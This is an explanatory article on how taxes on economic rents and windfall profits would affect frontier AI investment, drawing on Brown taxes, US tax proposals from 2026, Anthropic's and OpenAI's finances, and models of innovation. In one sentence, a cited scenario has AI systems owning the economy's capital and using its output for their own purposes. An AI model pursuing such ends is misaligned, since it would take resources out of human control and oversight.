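# How taxes on rents and windfall profits affect AI investment and innovation

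## Rents, windfall taxes and the finances of frontier AI firms

A tax on economic rent falls on the part of a return that investors did not need in order to invest. Economists have long favored such taxes because, in principle, a government can collect them without reducing the activity it taxes. Windfall taxes target rents less precisely. Governments usually introduce them after an industry has made profits that look exceptional, as several European countries did with energy companies in 2022.

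In 2026, members of the US Congress proposed several new taxes on AI, many of them aimed at frontier AI firms, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Some members wanted money for workers who lose their jobs to AI, others wanted data centers to pay for the strain they put on nearby communities, and a few wanted the public to own part of the industry. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has also argued that extreme inequality would "justify a more robust tax policy on basic moral grounds," according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026).

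The effect of such taxes on investment is disputed. They might change how much companies spend, which risks they take, whether people found new companies, and which countries they build in. They might also make developers race each other less, which some people would see as a reason to adopt them.

### Rent, normal return and quasi-rent

The normal return is the minimum risk-adjusted return that an investor needs in order to invest. Economic rent is any return above the minimum needed to induce someone to undertake an activity. Quasi-rent is profit that looks like rent once an investment has succeeded, but that investors had to expect beforehand to justify the cost and the risk of failure.

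Suppose a project costs $100 million and has a one-in-five chance of working. It brings in $600 million a year later if it works and nothing if it fails. Investors want an average return of 10 percent, so the average payoff has to reach $110 million. Because only one attempt in five succeeds, a success has to bring in at least five times that, or $550 million.

Suppose the project works and the company reports a profit of $500 million. Of this, $10 million is the normal return. Another $440 million is quasi-rent, because nobody would have invested without the prospect of earning it. The remaining $50 million is rent.

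The company's accounts show $600 million of receipts and $100 million of spending, but not how much of the profit is rent. That depends on the odds of success, which someone could only estimate before the money was invested, and the failures appear in other companies' accounts. If the chance of success had been one in two, $380 million of the profit would have been rent, and the accounts would have looked the same. Even the normal return appears as profit, because accountants deduct the interest that a company pays its lenders but not the return that its shareholders require.

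The split can determine whether a tax stops the project. A 50% tax on the true rent takes $25 million from the winner and leaves an average payoff of $115 million, so the project still goes ahead. A 50% tax on everything above the normal return takes $245 million. The winner keeps $355 million and the average payoff falls to $71 million, so investors stay away unless the government also refunds its share of the losses when projects fail.

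A rent tax targets only returns above the normal return. A windfall tax falls on profits that a government judges exceptional, often after firms have earned them. An ordinary corporate income tax falls on a company's receipts minus its deductible costs, so it usually taxes some of the normal return as well as quasi-rents and rents.

### How developers pay for frontier AI

Frontier AI firms spend heavily before they know how much their models will earn. A developer rents or builds computing capacity ("compute") to train a model, then needs more compute to run it for customers. Meanwhile, rivals release competing models and cut prices.

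The finances of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are well documented because the company had to publish them before selling shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September, against $1.4 billion a year earlier. Operating expenses of $17.5 billion led to an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Anthropic mainly blamed compute bought on short contracts, which costs more than compute under its multi-year deals. Price cuts and discounts also took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters.

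Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of this is due within twelve months. At the third quarter's pace, the company takes in about $68 billion a year, so its commitments equal roughly thirteen years of current sales.

Whether Anthropic is already profitable depends on the measure. In the third quarter, it had a net loss of $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes, and an operating loss of $567 million. Excluding stock-based pay and some charitable charges, it had an adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion, a margin of 15 percent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) calls the company profitable, citing a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.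 A windfall tax on profits would have to use one of these measures or define a new one.

Outside investors cover the gap between the spending and the hoped-for profit. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its share sale, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion, as AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports. That is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so most of the value must rest on future profits.

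Rents are also harder to find once the share price includes them. People who bought at $83 paid in advance for the rents the market expected Anthropic to earn. If those rents arrive as expected, the new shareholders earn only a normal return, because the gain went to people who held shares earlier. An unexpected tax on the company's rents would still cause the new shareholders a loss.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, seems to have been much further from profit in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, reports revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. These figures come from the journalist Ed Zitron's reporting, which the newsletter says the Financial Times verified, rather than from a public filing. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, its main supplier of compute and one of its investors. So if AI produces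 large rents, some may go to the companies that sell compute, and a tax on model developers alone would miss those rents.

Those suppliers are also spending heavily. In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that a few "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data centers, would invest $581 billion in 2026. Only part of that money will go toward data centers. Unlike the specialist developers, the biggest of these companies already make large profits they can draw on.

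Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. One quarter with an operating profit does little to change this, since a company can generally set its past losses against its first profits. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia are profitable, but by Ramzanali's figures they also received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

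A tax on rents would therefore collect little or nothing from the specialist developers today. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, accept that taxing a true windfall does not reduce the investment that produced it, but they warn that such windfalls are hard to capture and that substantial revenue may be years away. To raise money sooner, lawmakers would have to tax something that loss-making companies already have, rather than profits.

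### What the American proposals would tax

Most of the 2026 proposals do exactly that. Of Ramzanali's 34 options, only one goes by the name of a windfall profits tax. Sorted by what they fall on, the main proposals look like this:

- Profits. Senator Mark Kelly's bill includes a tax on the "excess profits" of AI firms, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). This is the nearest thing to a rent tax in Congress, though how near depends on what counts as "excess". Senator Mark Warner would work through the existing profits tax and stop companies from deducting the full cost of equipment for most AI data centers in the year they buy it.
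- Gross receipts, meaning sales before any costs. Senator Ron Wyden proposes a tax on data center operators at a rate in the "low single digits". Kelly's bill would also tax digital advertising revenue.
- Tokens, the small units of data that a model reads and writes. A House bill from Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs would charge 2 percent of the value of tokens or 3 percent of AI revenue, whichever raises more. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, explains that these are the rates for unemployment of 5 percent or less, and that they climb as unemployment does. Kelly's bill has a usage tax of this general kind too.
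- Electricity. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants an excise tax on the energy that data centers use. Virginia's lawmakers have already approved what Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, describe as apparently the first US tax tied directly to data center electricity.
- Shares. Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time 50 percent levy on large AI companies, payable in stock.

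Kelly's excess profits tax is the only one on this list designed to single out exceptional returns. Warner's bill moves the corporate income tax further from a rent tax, because delaying a company's deductions costs it money even on an investment that only just breaks even. The effect may be small, though. Lautz and colleagues, who oppose the bill, estimate that it would raise $29.9 billion over ten years and shrink the economy by less than 0.05 percent in the long run.

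Gross receipts taxes differ sharply from rent taxes because they apply to sales regardless of profit. Lautz and colleagues, writing for the center-right Tax Foundation, calculate that a 4 percent tax on gross receipts can take 40 percent of a company's net income, or even 200 percent, depending on its expenses. The share equals the tax rate divided by the profit margin, so the first figure corresponds to a 10 percent margin and the second to a 2 percent margin.

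For Anthropic, 4 percent of revenue would have been $464 million in the second quarter of 2026, nearly half of its operating profit. In the third quarter it would have been $680 million, which would have more than doubled the operating loss, to about $1.25 billion. A rent tax based on each quarter's operating result would have taken much less in the second quarter and nothing in the third.

A tax on receipts can also deter investment by a company that isn't losing money. If investors require a 10 percent return, a safe project that costs $100 million and returns $110 million earns no rent. A 4 percent tax on its receipts would still take $4.4 million of the $10 million gain, leaving investors with less than the return they require, so they would drop the project.

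This arithmetic assumes that the company bears the whole tax. If it can raise its prices, customers pay part of it. Gordon and Patel expect a token tax to spread through the economy this way because so many businesses use AI to produce something else. Some of the proposals also have aims that a rent tax could not serve. For example, if the concern about data centers is their demand for power, a tax that makes companies use less of it is working as intended. But neither a defense of rent taxes nor evidence against taxes on tokens or revenue applies to the other kind of tax.

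### Four positions on taxing AI profits

Four positions recur in the argument over taxing the profits themselves:

- A well-designed rent tax is neutral: it takes a share only of what investors did not need, so they make the same choices as they would have made without it.
- High profits are necessary to call forth innovation, because much of what looks like rent in a successful company is quasi-rent.
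- Fear of future taxes does the damage, since investors who expect a government to tax success after the fact will hold back now, whatever the law currently provides.
- A smaller prize is a benefit, because developers with less to win would race less and take more care.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because someone can believe that a rent tax is neutral in theory and still doubt that investors would trust a government to keep to it.

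The argument that taxes on rents don't distort investment depends on whether the state shares losses as well as gains, and on whether companies choose where to build based on the tax on a whole project or only the tax on a barely profitable investment. The claim that innovation needs high profits can be partly tested by looking at how inventions, start-up funding and the movement of researchers and founders responded to earlier tax changes. If fear of future taxes deters investment, the solution depends largely on whether a contract or treaty can bind later governments.

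The argument for a smaller prize holds only if developers are racing for profit and rivals in other countries don't take up the work that taxed firms drop. Senator Mike Rounds, who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, told Roll Call, "If you start to tax it, you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere." Rounds was objecting to both effects, but someone who wants a slower race would welcome the slowdown and worry only about development moving abroad.

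## The case that a tax on pure rent leaves investment unchanged

The economist E. Cary Brown described a neutral tax in *Business-Income Taxation and Investment Incentives* (1948). The state pays a fixed share of everything a company spends and takes the same share of everything it receives. Economists call this a Brown tax or a cash-flow tax.

### How the Brown tax works

Suppose a project costs $100 and brings in $130 a year later, and the tax rate is 60 percent. The state pays $60 of the cost and the investor pays $40. When the money comes in, the state takes $78 and the investor keeps $52. The investor has made $12 on $40, a return of 30 percent, the same as without the tax.

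The investor does lose the chance to earn 30 percent on the other $60. If the normal return is 10 percent, that $60 will earn $6 elsewhere instead of $18, so the investor is $12 worse off. The project returns $130, and investors would have accepted $110, so the rent is $20. The $12 loss is 60 percent of that rent, and the tax takes none of the normal return.

In general, a project with outlay C and receipts of present value R has a net present value of R − C without the tax. With a tax at rate t, the investor pays (1 − t)C and gets (1 − t)R, so the net present value is (1 − t)(R − C). At any rate below 100 percent, 1 − t is positive, so the tax doesn't change whether the project is worth doing.

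The tax doesn't change the best size for the project either, because whatever size makes R − C largest also makes (1 − t)(R − C) largest. Say the company could spend a second $100 to bring in $115, and a third $100 to bring in $105. If it requires a 10 percent return, it stops after the second. With the tax, the third $100 would cost the company $40 and return $42, still only 5 percent, so it stops at the same point.

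Brown's proof assumed that investors knew what they would earn. *Rent Taxes and Royalties in Designing Fiscal Regimes for Non-Renewable Resources* (Boadway and Keen, 2014) proves a version for a mine whose future prices and costs are uncertain. The owner chooses how much to invest at the start, how much to extract each year and when to close. A cash-flow tax at a constant rate t multiplies every year's cash flow by 1 − t, so it also multiplies the mine's value at every date by 1 − t. The owner therefore makes the same three choices as without the tax. An AI developer faces a similar problem in deciding how much compute to buy, how heavily to use it and when to retire a model, although a developer, unlike a mine, can move.

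Because the state shares the failures, it also doesn't have to know the odds of success or work out how much of a successful company's profit is quasi-rent. Suppose there are five of the $100 million projects described earlier, each with a one-in-five chance of bringing in $600 million. On average, one of them succeeds. With a 50 percent Brown tax, the state pays $250 million toward the five and takes $300 million from the winner, a gain of $50 million. Half of that gain is the normal return on the state's $250 million. The other $25 million is half of the true rent on one success.

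### Replacing refunds with later deductions

Governments are often reluctant to pay money to companies that make losses. But a company can be just as well off deducting its costs later, as long as the deductions grow with interest in the meantime.

The company enters its $100 outlay in a tax account. Each year it deducts part of the balance, plus interest on the whole balance. Suppose the interest rate is 4 percent and the company writes off the balance in two equal parts. In the first year it deducts $50 plus $4 of interest. In the second it deducts the remaining $50 plus $2 of interest. Discounted at 4 percent, the $54 is worth $51.92 today and the $52 is worth $48.08, which add up to exactly $100.

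Under any pattern of write-offs, the deductions have a present value equal to the original outlay. The opening balance, A0, is that outlay. A1 is the balance a year later, A2 is the balance a year after that, and r is the interest rate. The first deduction is the write-off, A0 − A1, plus interest of rA0, or (1 + r)A0 − A1 in total. Discounted by a year, it is worth A0 − A1/(1 + r). The second deduction, discounted by two years, is worth A1/(1 + r) − A2/(1 + r)², so A1 cancels when we add the two. Each later balance cancels in the same way, leaving only A0.

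So the tax office doesn't need to know how fast an asset really loses value. If a company writes off its chips too quickly, its larger early deductions are offset by the smaller balance it has left to earn interest. *On the design of a neutral business tax under uncertainty* (Bond and Devereux, 1995) shows that the tax office doesn't need to know the company's required rate of return either.

The right interest rate is the risk-free one, even for a very risky project. *Cash-Flow Business Taxation Revisited* (Boadway, Sato and Tremblay, 2016) credits this result to Fane (1987), who showed that it holds under uncertainty if the company is sure to get the relief eventually. The deduction is a fixed claim on the state, so it should have the same value whether or not the project fails. Bond and Devereux extended the result to companies that might go bankrupt, provided the state then refunds whatever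 they haven't yet deducted.

Interest of 4 percent on the delayed deduction is enough even for an investor who requires a 10 percent return, because it leaves the investor with as much as the Brown tax would if the refund were lent out at 4 percent. In the $130 project, an investor who gets no refund pays the full $100 and deducts $104 a year later. The tax is 60 percent of the remaining $26, or $15.60, which leaves $114.40. Under the Brown tax, the investor would keep $52 from the project and have $60 to spare at the start. Lent out at 4 percent, the $60 would grow to $62.40, for the same total of $114.40.

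A project expected to return only $110 just meets the 10 percent requirement. After tax, the investor expects $106.40, which is still worth the $100 invested. Of this, $62.40 is certain and worth $60 today when discounted at 4 percent, while the other $44 is risky and worth $40 when discounted at 10 percent. A company that applied its usual 10 percent hurdle to the whole amount would reject the project by mistake, so the result depends on investors valuing the safe part separately.

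A higher interest rate would be too generous. At 15 percent, $100 spent today becomes a deduction of $115 next year, which saves $69 in tax. That saving is worth about $66 now, so the company bears only $34 of the cost but still keeps 40 percent of the receipts. It will then spend money on things that aren't worth what they cost. Boadway and Keen note that people in the resource industries call this "gold-plating."

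A higher rate can be justified if companies doubt they will ever get the deduction. Bond and Devereux (2003), cited by Boadway and Keen, suggest that the rate should then include compensation for that risk. For example, if there is a one-in-ten chance of losing the deduction within a year, the balance would have to grow by about 15.6 percent rather than 4 percent to be worth the same on average.

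One such tax is the allowance for corporate equity, which lets companies deduct a notional return on their shareholders' money as well as the interest on their loans. Boadway and colleagues list Brazil, Italy, Croatia and Belgium among the countries that have used it.

### What goes wrong without each condition

For the tax to leave investment unchanged, the state has to share every cost, including those that nobody pays in cash. If a project's receipts exceed its cash costs by $20 in present value and the founder's unpaid effort is worth $10, the project is worth $10, and without a tax the founder goes ahead. A 60 percent cash-flow tax would leave $8 of the $20, which is less than the effort is worth, so the founder would give up the project. If the founder could deduct the effort, the tax would be $6 and the project would still be worth $4.

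In this example, any tax rate above 50 percent stops the project. More generally, at a tax rate t, a project goes ahead only if its undeducted costs are no more than a share 1 − t of its cash value. That limit is 40 percent at a tax rate of 60 percent but only 5 percent at a rate of 95 percent, so the case for very high rates on rent depends on measuring costs very accurately.

Founders also compare their project with a job, whose salary would be taxed too. If the $10 is the salary the founder gives up, and wages also face a 60 percent tax, the job pays only $4 after tax and the founder still prefers the project. Boadway and colleagues report a more general result from Kanniainen and Panteghini (2012), who found that a cash-flow tax distorts the decision to start a company unless its rate equals the tax rate on the wage the founder could earn elsewhere.

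Larger companies also have costs that are easy to miss. Boadway and Keen (2009) say in *Theoretical Perspectives on Resource Tax Design* that a rent tax must allow for the risk premium that investors require and for any part of shareholders' returns that rewards managerial skill. Stock-based pay is another such cost. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit leaves it out, so a tax on that figure would treat what the company pays its researchers in shares as if it were rent.

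Relief for losses has to be certain, because a state that takes 60 percent of the profits from successful projects and pays nothing toward the losses of failed ones makes risky projects less attractive than safe ones. But according to Boadway and colleagues, Britain's Meade Report of 1978 and a US presidential panel in 2005 both recommended cash-flow taxes without proposing refunds for companies that close down with unused losses.

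The tax rate must also stay the same. If it is 30 percent when a company spends and 60 percent when it earns, the investor in the $130 project pays $70 and gets back $52. If the rate falls from 60 to 30 percent instead, the investor pays $40 and gets back $91, so even some projects that lose money before tax become attractive. Bond and Devereux show that the rate must be a known constant even when the tax base exactly matches the rent earned in each period. A tax with higher rates for more profitable years violates this condition without any change in the law, since a developer would deduct its early spending at a low rate and pay a high rate on its later profits.

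The proof assumes that a company's only alternative to a project is not doing it, so the result can fail when the company could do the project in another country instead. Suppose a company can carry out a project only once, and that it would be worth $20 at home and $15 in a country without the tax. A 60 percent rent tax leaves $8 at home, so the company takes the project abroad, even though the tax takes only rent. If both countries had the same tax, the company would keep $8 at home or $6 abroad, so it would stay. Much of the theory of rent taxes concerns oil and minerals, where the problem is smaller because a deposit can't be moved.

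The last condition is that companies can raise money for any project worth doing. An immediate refund makes this easier, since under a 60 percent tax the investor in a $100 project needs to find only $40. With a later deduction, the company has to find the whole $100. In principle it could borrow $60 against the future tax relief, but a start-up may not find a lender who trusts that the relief will come. An established company can also run short. If it has $50 of profit to reinvest and can't deduct the new spending until next year, the tax leaves it with $20, and it must borrow the other $30 or invest less.

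When finance is scarce, a Brown tax can even increase investment. Boadway and colleagues model founders who borrow from banks, which must pay to check whether a borrower that declares bankruptcy is really insolvent. If the banks can deduct that cost, the tax doesn't change who starts a company, how likely each company is to go bankrupt or how much profit each founder expects. But founders who were not already at the maximum size invest more, because the state puts up part of the money and their own wealth can therefore support a larger project at the same risk of bankruptcy. At a 60 percent rate, the model implies two and a half times as much capital, up to that maximum. That figure isn't a forecast, since it depends on simplifications such as a single period and a constant return on each extra unit of capital, but the result is a counterexample to the idea that a rent tax that isn't neutral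 must reduce investment.

### Taxing the rents from AI

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood apply the argument to an economy in which machines do most of the valuable work. They expect wage taxes to raise a shrinking share of output as labor's share falls, which makes it more worthwhile to find and tax rents. They say that, in theory, a cash-flow tax can isolate those rents if companies deduct investment immediately and don't also deduct interest, since deducting both would count the same cost twice.

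Korinek and Lockwood's formal model is about fixed factors, which are inputs that nobody can produce more of. A tax on the income from such a factor can't reduce its supply. Land is the usual example, and for an AI economy they suggest radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare earth deposits and certain unique datasets. They warn that some of these may only look fixed. The known deposits of a rare earth are limited at any time, but companies can invest in finding more. The same caution seems to apply to datasets, because if a company paid to collect one in the hope of using it for AI, at least part of the income from it is a quasi-rent.

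Korinek and Lockwood extend the argument informally to monopoly rents, which could be large if a few companies dominate AI. They also apply it to the companies that produce compute. A tax on owning computing hardware would discourage people from buying it, but a tax on a chip producer's monopoly rents need not reduce supply. This distinction matters if much of the rent from AI goes to suppliers, as OpenAI's payments to Microsoft suggest.

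In Korinek and Lockwood's most extreme scenario, AI systems own the economy's capital and use much of its output for their own purposes. Governments could then tax whatever rents they could identify at close to 100 percent without affecting investment. This follows from the definition of rent, so it doesn't show whether any particular company's profits are rents. Korinek and Lockwood warn that some apparent rents are quasi-rents, and that some high returns may be necessary to keep innovation going.

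Korinek and Lockwood's practical suggestion for this scenario is less convincing. They would supplement a general tax on AI capital with windfall taxes that apply when returns pass a threshold. Unless the state also shared the losses of companies below the threshold, such taxes could stop investment by taking quasi-rents, as the 50 percent tax on everything above the normal return did in the earlier example. They also consider a government that can't tell rents from the normal return and has to tax both at one rate. They find that if the government can't raise enough from taxes on consumption, rents justify a higher rate than it would otherwise choose. But the tax is then no longer neutral, because the government accepts some lost investment in exchange for revenue.

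Other economists recommend taxing AI profits based on models that leave out how the AI came to exist. In Jackson and Kanik's *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), a monopolist hires workers to produce AI and limits output to keep the price up. Any profit tax below 100 percent leaves its price and output unchanged, by the same algebra as Brown's, because the output that maximizes profit before tax also maximizes profit after tax. At 100 percent, the monopolist has no reason to prefer one output over another. Jackson and Kanik assume that it then produces as much as a competitive industry would, so their finding that a full profit tax restores competition depends on that assumption.

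In this model, the productivity of AI rises for reasons outside the model. No company has to pay for research to raise it, so a profit tax can't slow its growth. The model therefore supports the claim that a monopolist wouldn't respond to a profit tax by supplying less of its existing AI, but it can't be used to judge whether the tax would discourage spending on better AI.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) simulates which taxes reach the profits that a foreign AI owner earns from its intellectual property. In the simulation, corporate taxes and taxes on robots, compute or tokens largely miss this rent, but a tax in the country where the AI is used, such as a levy on digital services or on the license fees that companies send abroad, can capture it. A levy on digital revenue is not a Brown tax, because the state doesn't share the costs. This doesn't affect the rent in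 Wossnig's main experiments, which fix it at a constant share of the value produced by cognitive work, or roughly an eighth of total output. Wossnig calls this assumption conservative, since the rent might grow as AI becomes essential and owners gain more power over prices. The assumption would be less conservative if developers responded to the tax by spending less on the models that generate the rent.

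## The case that high profits are needed to call forth innovation

A new idea costs money to develop, but once it exists, other people can use it without developing it again. If rivals can copy a product freely, competition pushes its price down toward the cost of supplying one more unit, and the developer never recovers the cost of inventing it. A company that expects this won't develop the product. On this view, profit above production cost pays for new ideas, so taxing away much of that profit will lead companies to develop fewer of them.

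Suppose an AI product would cost $100 million to develop. Customers would value it at $400 million more than it costs to run, and the developer could charge enough to keep $150 million of that. A 50 percent tax on the $150 million, with no deduction for development costs, would leave the developer with $75 million. That is less than the product would cost to develop, so the developer would drop it. The government would collect nothing, customers would miss out on $250 million in value, and the developer would miss out on $50 million in profit.

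A tax that keeps a new product from appearing usually harms society more than one that raises the price of an existing product. The first customers to stop buying after a price increase are those who barely wanted the product, whereas a product that never appears is also lost to the people who would have valued it most.

A 50 percent Brown tax wouldn't stop this product from being developed, because the state would also pay half the development cost. So this part of the argument applies only to taxes that don't give relief for the full cost of innovation, including failed attempts.

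### The benefits that innovators don't keep

Even without a tax, the developer in this example would keep only a sixth of the $300 million net benefit. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, a 2004 working paper by the economist William Nordhaus, estimates that innovators usually capture far less. Using data from after the Second World War, it puts their share at 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations to society, net of the cost of producing them. Marginal Revolution's *The returns from innovation* (2004) quotes the economist Don Boudreaux, who concludes that society pays "a paltry $2.20" for every $100 of benefit.

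Companies ignore the benefits they can't charge for, so they turn down some projects that would benefit society. If the AI product cost $160 million to develop, the company would lose $10 million by making it, although society as a whole would gain $240 million. People who want low taxes on innovators argue that there is already too little innovation, and that a tax that discourages it further does far more damage than the lost profits.

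Nordhaus's figure doesn't show how much innovation a tax would prevent, because it is an average and a tax matters most for projects that are close to being dropped. The figure does show that a great deal of innovation happened even though innovators kept very little of the value. Some may have wanted things other than money, and Marginal Revolution suggests that the hope of fame partly makes up for how little they keep.

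The estimate is better evidence for subsidizing innovation than for leaving its profits untaxed. A Brown tax wouldn't make the $160 million project profitable, but it wouldn't add to the shortfall either. If the state instead paid 60 percent of the cost and took 50 percent of the profit, the developer would spend $64 million to keep $75 million and would go ahead. The state would lose $21 million, and customers would gain $250 million.

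### Jones's calculation of the best top tax rate

A subsidy like this works only if the government can tell what to subsidize. Jones (2022) argues in *Taxing Top Incomes in a World of Ideas* that it often can't. Governments can fund basic research directly, but much of the work of turning it into products doesn't count as research in company accounts. Walmart, for example, reported no research spending in 2018.

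In Jones's model, entrepreneurs do this applied work, and a high income is their reward. A higher top tax rate makes them work less hard, so they produce fewer ideas. Because everyone can use an idea at the same time, having fewer ideas lowers output and wages across the economy. The model also has managers who don't create ideas, and their effort affects other people's incomes much less.

The size of the effect depends on two numbers. One is the importance of ideas, which is the percentage by which output rises when the stock of applied ideas grows by 1 percent. The other is how strongly effort responds to the "keep rate", the share of each extra dollar that a top earner keeps after tax. Jones's baseline values are 0.5 and 0.2. Their product is 0.1, so a 1 percent rise in the keep rate raises GDP by about 0.1 percent in the long run.

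Cutting the top rate from 75 to 50 percent doubles the share of each additional dollar that top earners keep, which raises GDP by about 7 percent. Top earners' income above the threshold is about 10 percent of GDP, so the cut loses revenue worth 2.5 percent of GDP before anyone changes their behavior. If the whole loss fell on the bottom 90 percent, it would cost them about 2.8 percent of their income, which is less than they would gain from the higher GDP.

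Jones's formula for the top rate that raises the most revenue starts at 100 percent and subtracts the tax lost on ordinary incomes when GDP falls. It then divides the result by a number that reflects the fall in top earners' own incomes. In the baseline, the subtraction is about 22 percentage points and the divisor is about 1.2, which gives 65 percent. The formula for the rate that is best for workers also counts the wages they lose, so it gives a lower answer. With effort responding at 0.2, Jones finds these rates:

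| Importance of ideas | Top rate that raises the most revenue | Top rate that is best for workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ideas ignored) | 91% | 76% |
| 1/8 | 84% | 57% |
| 1/4 | 77% | 40% |
| 1/2 (baseline) | 65% | 9% |
| 1 | 45% | −43% |

In the introduction, Jones compares a best tax rate of 91 percent with one of 9 percent, but the two rates differ both in the goal of the tax and in whether they account for the tax's effect on new ideas. Accounting for ideas lowers the rate that is best for workers' welfare from 76 to 9 percent, and the rate that raises the most revenue from 91 to 65 percent.

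The 9 percent rate also depends heavily on how strongly effort responds to taxes. It rises to 50 percent if the response is 0.1 and falls to −26 percent, a subsidy, if it is 0.3. Jones takes this range from studies of how top earners' incomes and inventors' patents respond to taxes. The importance of ideas is even less certain, since Jones infers it from long-run growth in incomes and in the number of researchers. Jones says the paper is meant to show that the effect on ideas is too large to leave out, not to estimate the best tax rate.

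Jones's model is about top earners' labor income, so its rates don't carry over to a tax on AI companies' profits. A company can deduct its researchers' salaries and, at least eventually, its spending on compute, but an entrepreneur can't deduct effort. This is why the founder in the earlier example gave up a project under a cash-flow tax. A profit tax on AI companies would therefore discourage innovation in the way Jones describes mainly where founders and employees are rewarded in shares. Governments can also see far more of what frontier AI firms spend on innovation than of what a company like Walmart spends, which makes a subsidy more practical.

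A model by Jaimovich and Rebelo (2017), which Jones describes, is closer to the question because its tax falls on companies' profits. The researchers in the model differ in talent. At low tax rates, a small increase mostly discourages the least talented, so growth hardly changes. At high rates, an increase starts to discourage the most talented, and growth falls much more. The best rate in the model is about 30 to 35 percent. This supports the case against very high taxes on profits, but not against moderate ones.

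### OpenAI's cap on investors' returns

OpenAI is a rare example of a frontier AI firm whose investors agreed to a cap on their returns. It began as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money for compute and staff. OpenAI (2019) limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. It expected to set lower caps for later investors.

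In 2020, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a reason for limiting returns. He said a company that built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, might capture an enormous share of all future wealth. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes him as saying this would be "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have."

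OpenAI's profit cap worked like a 100 percent tax on investors' returns above a threshold, with no refund for losses. An investor who can earn at most 100 times the stake needs at least a one-in-a-hundred chance of success to break even on average. If the cap is five times the stake, the chance must be at least one in five. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that they were down to single-digit multiples.

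OpenAI did raise money on these terms, including $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. At the time, it thought it would need about $10 billion in total to build AGI. By the end of 2024, large companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and OpenAI (2024) wrote that investors "need conventional equity" at that scale.

OpenAI had already raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 on the condition that it remove the cap and end the nonprofit's control, as Hu reported in *OpenAI closes $6.6 billion funding haul with investment from Microsoft and Nvidia*. If it didn't do so within two years, the investors could take their money back or renegotiate the price. The Japanese investment company SoftBank then agreed to lead a further investment of up to $40 billion, half of which depended on OpenAI changing how it divided its returns by about the end of 2025. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding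 Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) gives the terms as $10 billion at once, then up to $30 billion more if OpenAI made the change or $10 billion more if it didn't.

In a letter to employees published by OpenAI (2025), Altman gave a different reason for dropping the cap. He wrote that it had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies." The two reasons are related, because an investor who can buy uncapped shares in a rival has less reason to accept a cap.

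OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every shareholder now owns ordinary stock. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held about 27 percent. The Foundation will get extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, so the other shareholders would still give up a little of a gain that large. SoftBank paid the rest of its investment that December.

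The Foundation kept control of the company, although those who invested in October 2024 had wanted its control to end. This suggests that the limit on returns mattered more than control, at least to SoftBank, whose published condition concerned only how returns were divided.

Even so, the case is little evidence of what a tax would do. The cap applied to one company while its rivals had none. A national tax would apply to every developer in the country, so investors could avoid it only by investing abroad or outside AI. Under a Brown tax, the government would also share investors' losses, which the cap didn't do.

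Investors may also demand better terms even if they would have accepted the old ones. SoftBank had committed $20 billion even if the change never happened, and Fortune (2024) wrote only that some potential investors "may have" declined because of the cap and the structure. Some of the benefit also went to existing investors. According to Hu, OpenAI's valuation rose from $14 billion in 2021 to $157 billion in October 2024, so 2021 investors whose returns were capped at a single-digit multiple may already have reached their caps on paper. Paying them more couldn't bring in money they had already invested, though it might have encouraged later investors to expect similar treatment.

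### Profits at other people's expense

The spillover argument assumes that innovators create more value than they receive, which may not hold when a company profits by taking customers from a rival. Suppose a developer spends $500 million on a slightly better model and wins $1 billion of profit that a competitor would otherwise have earned, while customers gain only $100 million from the improvement. The developer is $500 million better off, but the $1 billion has only moved from one company to another. Society as a whole is $400 million worse off, and a tax that stopped the project would avoid that loss.

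Economists have built such cases into the theory of income tax. As Jones summarizes their work, Rothschild and Scheuer (2016) find that the best top rate is higher if some of the effort that taxes discourage is rent-seeking, or trying to gain at other people's expense. Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl (2017) model people's choice of career and suggest that research and engineering tend to benefit others, while finance and law may harm them. Ideally, each career would have its own tax rate, but a government limited to a single top rate must average the benefits and harms across careers.

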